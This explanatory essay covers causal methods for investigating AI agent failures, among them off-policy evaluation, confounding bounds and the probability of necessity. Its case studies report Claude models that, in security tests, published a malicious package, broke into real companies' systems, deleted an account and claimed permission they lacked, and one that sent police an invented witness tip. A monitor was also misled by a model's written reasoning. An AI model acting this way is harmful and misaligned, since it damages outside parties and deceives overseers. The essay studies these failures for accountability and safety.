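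A company can also build some randomness into its agent before anything goes wrong. Jiang and Xie note that operators of recommendation systems and similar one-step applications often do this. For example, the company could make the agent run the check in a random 5% of the migrations where the agent would otherwise skip it. The company should be much more reluctant to make a careful agent skip checks at random on live databases.

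The effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), is a common diagnostic for whether a few episodes dominate the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of how to evaluate language models, warns that a high value doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a tenth of the databases are very large and the agent never checks those. The effective sample size is then about 18, only slightly below the 20 with full coverage. But every episode with a large database has a weight of zero, so the ordinary importance sampling estimate is the same as if the target policy would never lose a large database.

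### Unrecorded probabilities

Importance sampling also needs the probability that the logging policy gave each logged action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) treats the logging policy as unknown, because logs may mix several models, prompts and versions. The developer may also have deleted a model, or may offer it only through an interface that hides these probabilities.

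Recalculating the probabilities later isn't always reliable. According to *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a model with the same weights can assign different probabilities to the same text when different software runs it. Small differences multiply over a long response. If the recalculated probability of each token in a 500-token response is 1% too high, the probability of the whole response is too high by a factor of about 145. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but an investigator can't count on that.

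But the exact wording rarely matters. If the model is still available and the log contains its full input, she can estimate the 20% by having the model repeat just that choice, as in the test for a habit, without carrying out any of the actions. If the log contains only part of the input, the estimate may be wrong, and so may everything that depends on it.

### Hidden influences on the choice

An incomplete log can also hide confounding. If an unlogged factor, such as the memory file in the earlier example, led the agent to check risky databases more often, the logs would overstate the loss rate under "always check". Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can't be evaluated exactly in such cases. They calculate bounds instead, by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects the agent's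 choices.

For the migration, suppose hidden information could at most double or halve the odds that the agent runs the check. The average probability is 20%, so the probability for any particular migration lies between 11% and 33%, and its correct weight lies between 3 and 9. The two losses after a check then contribute between 6 and 18 to the weighted total, which puts the estimated loss rate between 6% and 18%. If hidden information could change the odds threefold, the upper bound would rise to 26%, the agent's present loss rate. Leaving sampling error aside, the conclusion that always checking would help therefore holds unless hidden information can change the odds at least threefold. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) recommends increasing the assumed confounding in this way to see how quickly the bounds widen.

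This problem is much worse in long episodes. If hidden information can change the odds of each check by up to 10%, the correct weight for one check is at most 5.4 instead of 5, but the product over ten checks could be more than twice what the investigator calculated. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias the estimate. They offer a practical way to calculate bounds when the confounding mainly affects one decision, which may be a reasonable assumption for a single backup check. A memory file that the agent consults throughout the episode is harder to handle. The 2022 paper found that existing methods give extremely wide bounds when the hidden factor persists over time.

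### Tests on language-model agents

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested the standard estimators on language-model agents that answered questions, carried out simulated science experiments and household tasks, and shopped in a simulated online store. They made weaker versions of each agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones, and ran every version to measure its true performance. They then used each estimator to rank the versions from a different model's logs, and scored the ranking by its correlation with the true one, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a perfectly reversed one.

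Importance sampling had an average correlation of −0.61, the doubly robust estimator −0.15, fitted Q evaluation 0.10, and weighted importance sampling 0.48. When half the actions were random, the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and the researchers attribute much of weighted importance sampling's correlation to rounding errors in extremely small weights. The importance-sampling and doubly robust methods used the logging model's action probabilities, which an outside investigator would often lack.

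The researchers' own method averaged 0.82. It learns from the logs to simulate the environment's responses, then runs the new agent in that simulation. This is encouraging, but most of the comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, and in one of them the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Ranking agents by how often they act at random is also easier than comparing two competent ones. And to decide whether a check is worthwhile, an investigator needs the loss rates of 30% and 10%, which she could not get from a correct ranking.

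Other methods don't need action probabilities because the new model writes fresh responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that responses cost more to grade than to generate, so evaluators can score the new ones with an automatic judge calibrated on a smaller set of trusted grades. *OTROPE* (2026) matches a new model's ungraded responses to graded responses from the logs. Both approaches suit a model that answers a prompt. But an agent's fresh response gives only its next action, and evaluators still have to find out or simulate what the environment would do.

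### From an average to one failure

Suppose the log were so large that the investigator knew the 10% exactly. She could then use the earlier formula for ordinary logs to put a lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN):

PN ≥ (0.26 − 0.10)/0.24 = 0.67

The upper bound is still 1, so even a perfect log leaves the same range as forced runs, for the same reason. Narrowing that range to a single number requires an assumption about luck, such as the one in Oberst and Sontag's method.

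With a realistic log, even the lower bound is uncertain. After 100 migrations, the interval for the loss rate under "always check" is 3% to 30%, so the lower bound on PN ranges from 0 to 0.96. After 400 migrations, the range is 0.31 to 0.87. Both ranges treat the agent's own loss rate as known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

The investigator may also want to use only the migrations that resemble the one that failed, such as those with a storage fault if that run had one. Only about 25 of 100 migrations had a storage fault, and the agent ran the check in about five of those. The estimate would be more relevant to the lost database, but its standard error would be about 13 points.

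## Investigating failures of deployed agents

Investigators of real failures rarely have fixed numbers like those in the migration example. They must work out what the agent knew, re-run what they can and decide how much they can conclude from the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to do this. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models entered outside organisations' systems without permission. The models were taking security tests, not working for customers, but the systems they entered were real.

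In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave it access. Its instructions didn't list which systems were in bounds, and it ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. There were seven runs in all, four of them in one incident, and each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

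Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, mainly because of a closer reading of the transcripts and a set of re-runs with edited histories. It said it should not have inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning alone.

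### A model that discounted signs of a real network

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database.

The model had plenty of evidence that the network was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response from the run in isolation, and they attributed 79% of the responses to real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

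The model's decision was faulty even on its own estimate of whether the target was real. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing to the real repository would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When the researchers paused the transcript there and asked how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5%. At 5%, stopping is the better choice if harming outsiders is more than 20 times as bad as abandoning a test exercise. When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

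The re-runs suggest that the model's written belief that it was in a simulation did not drive its decision. Adding evidence that the network was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of re-runs that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of re-runs with or without the added evidence. It dropped its original route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs. The failure therefore seems to come less from what the model knew than from how much risk to other people it would accept.

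A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped, so the upper and lower bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) coincide. The probability that a reminder would have stopped the next step therefore equals the re-run rate for each position. Neither rate applies to a clear statement of scope in the original instructions, which the model would have read dozens of turns before.

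In re-runs of a single turn from the moment of commitment, the model went ahead about 77% of the time, so continuing was not a slip. The 45% above comes from re-runs of five turns, which the researchers scored differently. The gap between the two figures supports Anthropic's advice to trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. In 150 runs of a similar but simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, and a model that believed it was in a simulation was right, so the newer models' improvement is more informative than the percentages.

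### A model that didn't ask for permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the run, it came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account.

When the researchers paused the run and questioned this model, it identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. In 75% of answers, it also said it had permission. When they asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

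The shared name and the false statement about internet access gave the model some reason to think that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. But the stakes rose once it identified a real business, and it could have stopped to check whether the business had agreed to take part. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. Its main flaw was that it did something irreversible without first gathering information.

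Anthropic tested this by changing what the model had read just before it approached the company.

| Change | Re-runs that approached the company | Re-runs that went beyond reading pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system refusing access | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

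Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made no clear difference because the model already believed it. By the earlier formula, the probability that a refusal notice would have prevented the next approach is at least 1 − 23/69 = 0.67 and could be as high as 1. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs of each kind, in which case sampling error puts the lower bound anywhere between about 0.42 and 0.81. These estimates cover only the next few steps, so they don't show whether the company's data would have been safe for the rest of a long run.

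The four runs in this incident were largely similar, and all of them attacked the same company. The run that the researchers studied most closely found user accounts that other runs had probably left behind. If several runs exposed the same records, applying the but-for test to each run separately would wrongly imply that none of them caused the exposure, as happened with the corrupt and deleted backup. An investigator should then ask what would have happened if the model had chosen differently in all four runs.

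### A lucky decision to stop

In a third incident, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours, which made the model's task impossible. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, a more careful check than Mythos 5 made, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then broke into an outside organisation's system. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

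The agent ran sensible tests but interpreted the results one-sidedly. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model, shown the same items one at a time, judged that 66% did. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the error was systematic.

The model was right to stop, but it usually didn't when Anthropic re-ran it from that point. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so a reader of the original transcript would probably overrate its judgement. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have stopped within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. If whatever made it continue once kept making it continue, the share could stay close to 5.5%. The researchers don't know which is nearer the truth, but in either case the model would have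 failed to stop within 100 actions in most runs.

The lack of a way out also contributed. In another set of re-runs, which started from the point where the model lost its target, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time. Because no re-run continued, the estimated PN for the missing exit is 1, regardless of how often the model continues without an exit. This estimate assumes the simulated situation was close enough to the original.

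In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and issued a command to abort. A fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and meanwhile entered a third party's machine without ever questioning whether it had permission. Anthropic did not re-run this incident, so it is unknown how much the fault affected the model's behaviour.

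### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several milder failures from ordinary tasks. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report, one page concerned an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

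The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit forms in general. That gap may explain why the model submitted one, but it doesn't excuse the content, because nothing the model had read supported a witness statement. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of these failures. An engineer could test that by rerunning the model from the point where the page loads, with and without a ban on forms. Repeated runs would also show whether the model tends to invent evidence or did so by chance.

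Luck limited the harm, because the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. That is a fair description of the result, but it has no bearing on whether the decision was good.

The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The delay was a failure of monitoring, and a separate investigation of the people and software responsible would have to judge it by the information available in July.

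### When the environment and the decision are both necessary

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the security incidents to the environment: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." The article is right that a properly isolated test would have prevented them, and Anthropic agrees. But the outside organisations would also have been safe if the models had stopped. The open connection and the decision to proceed were both but-for causes, so identifying one doesn't rule out the other.

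The version of the migration example with a storage fault shows why. The company loses data 90% of the time if the fault is present and the agent skips the check, and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose the fault was present, the agent skipped the check, and the company lost its data. As calculated earlier, the probability that a check would have prevented the loss is at least 0.89. The probability that working storage would have prevented it is also at least 0.89.

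These probabilities add up to at least 1.78, which is possible because they aren't shares of a whole. A manager who hears that the storage fault was "89% responsible" would be wrong to conclude that the agent was at most 11% responsible. Shapley values are shares, and would assign 40 points of the 80-point increase in risk to each cause, but they don't measure how likely either repair was to save this database.

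A separate incident suggests that this kind of behaviour can occur without the misconfiguration. Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had connected it to the internet deliberately. The task was different, so comparing the two incidents can't show how much the misconfiguration added to the risk.

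Investigators may also need to know what decisions were made during training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

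That result supports including the exercises in future. It doesn't settle whether leaving them out was a bad decision at the time, when the company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and had found only a small difference in alignment in its tests. The researchers found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, so they can't say how likely the other version was to avoid the incident.

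### The developer's account and outside investigations

Almost all of these findings come from the company that built the models. It had reason to want a mild verdict, although its September report is harsher than its July one. According to the report, the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

Outside assessments have been more tentative about what the models believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute, after its own test, was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

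METR has also examined an incident at OpenAI in which agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such statements help readers judge how independent an investigation was.

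The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to have deeper access in future. They should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

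*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* calls for replay certificates. It also calls for investigators to test any claim about an agent's history by re-running the case, or to use a method already validated on a representative set of cases with tested causes. Anthropic's edited re-runs meet part of this standard. But in the longer re-runs, another Claude model supplied the environment's responses, which Anthropic warns may have produced unrepresentative behaviour. Anthropic also reports no replay certificate.

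A transcript can also mislead independent investigators. Anthropic ran an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 record, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. It had flagged so few at first because it, too, relied on the model's repeated claim that nothing was real. A reviewer should therefore judge the actions and the evidence before reading the agent's explanation.

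### Records that an investigation needs

Each step of the diagnosis depends on records that somebody has to keep before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received at each step | Judging the decision on the agent's information |
| Model version, instructions and sampling settings | Re-running the agent that failed instead of a later one |
| Probability of each action | Distinguishing a habit from a slip, and estimating from logs how another policy would have done |
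| Snapshots of files, databases and running programs | Restarting the agent from the point of decision |
| Position of each random stream | Replaying the run exactly, and changing a decision while keeping the same luck |
| Tool responses and their times | Rebuilding a state without a snapshot, and checking that a replay matches |
| Comparable successful runs | Finding out how common the suspected fault is when nothing goes wrong |

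The first record is harder to keep in a long run, because software may replace earlier text with a summary to save space. This happened twice to Mythos 5. The model almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems before the second summary, but it did so in about 40% of answers immediately afterwards. The log therefore has to include the summaries.

Finding the failures also requires complete records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. To estimate a failure rate, an investigator would also need to count the runs in which a model reached the internet, had no legitimate way to finish its task, and stopped.

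Laws are beginning to require some of these records. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to log events automatically once its rules for them take effect. Providers will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. They will generally have to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. Before reporting it, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects the evidence that a re-run depends on.

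California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also set a 15-day deadline for developers of the most advanced models. The deadline applies only to a short list of extreme events, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a false tip to the police.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would not have found it.

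### A short form for the verdict

A report on a failure can state its verdict in five lines. The table shows these lines for the migration and the Opus 4.7 run.

| | Migration | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Faulty: skipping the check raised the expected cost by $19,000 | Faulty: the model knew the company was real and didn't check for permission |
| Habit or slip | Habit: 40 of 50 re-runs skipped the check | Habit from this point: 69% of re-runs approached the company |
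| Range for PN | 0.67 to 1, compared with running the check | 0.67 to 1, compared with seeing a refusal notice; next few steps only |
| Assumptions | The measured loss rates apply to this migration | The edited transcripts produce realistic behaviour, and the automated scoring is accurate |
| Not tested | Why the agent skipped the check | Whether the notice would have protected the company for the whole run |

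The PN line has to name the alternative, because the same failure can have a different range for each thing that might have changed. The Opus 4.7 range is for a missing piece of information. The range for the open internet connection would be a separate entry, and a high value there would not change the first.

An investigation may have to leave some questions open. For the police tip, the submitted message is enough to call the decision faulty. But one episode is too little evidence to tell whether the fault was a habit or a one-off slip. Without re-runs under clearer instructions, the probability that the gap in the instructions was necessary for the failure (PN) could be anything from 0 to 1.
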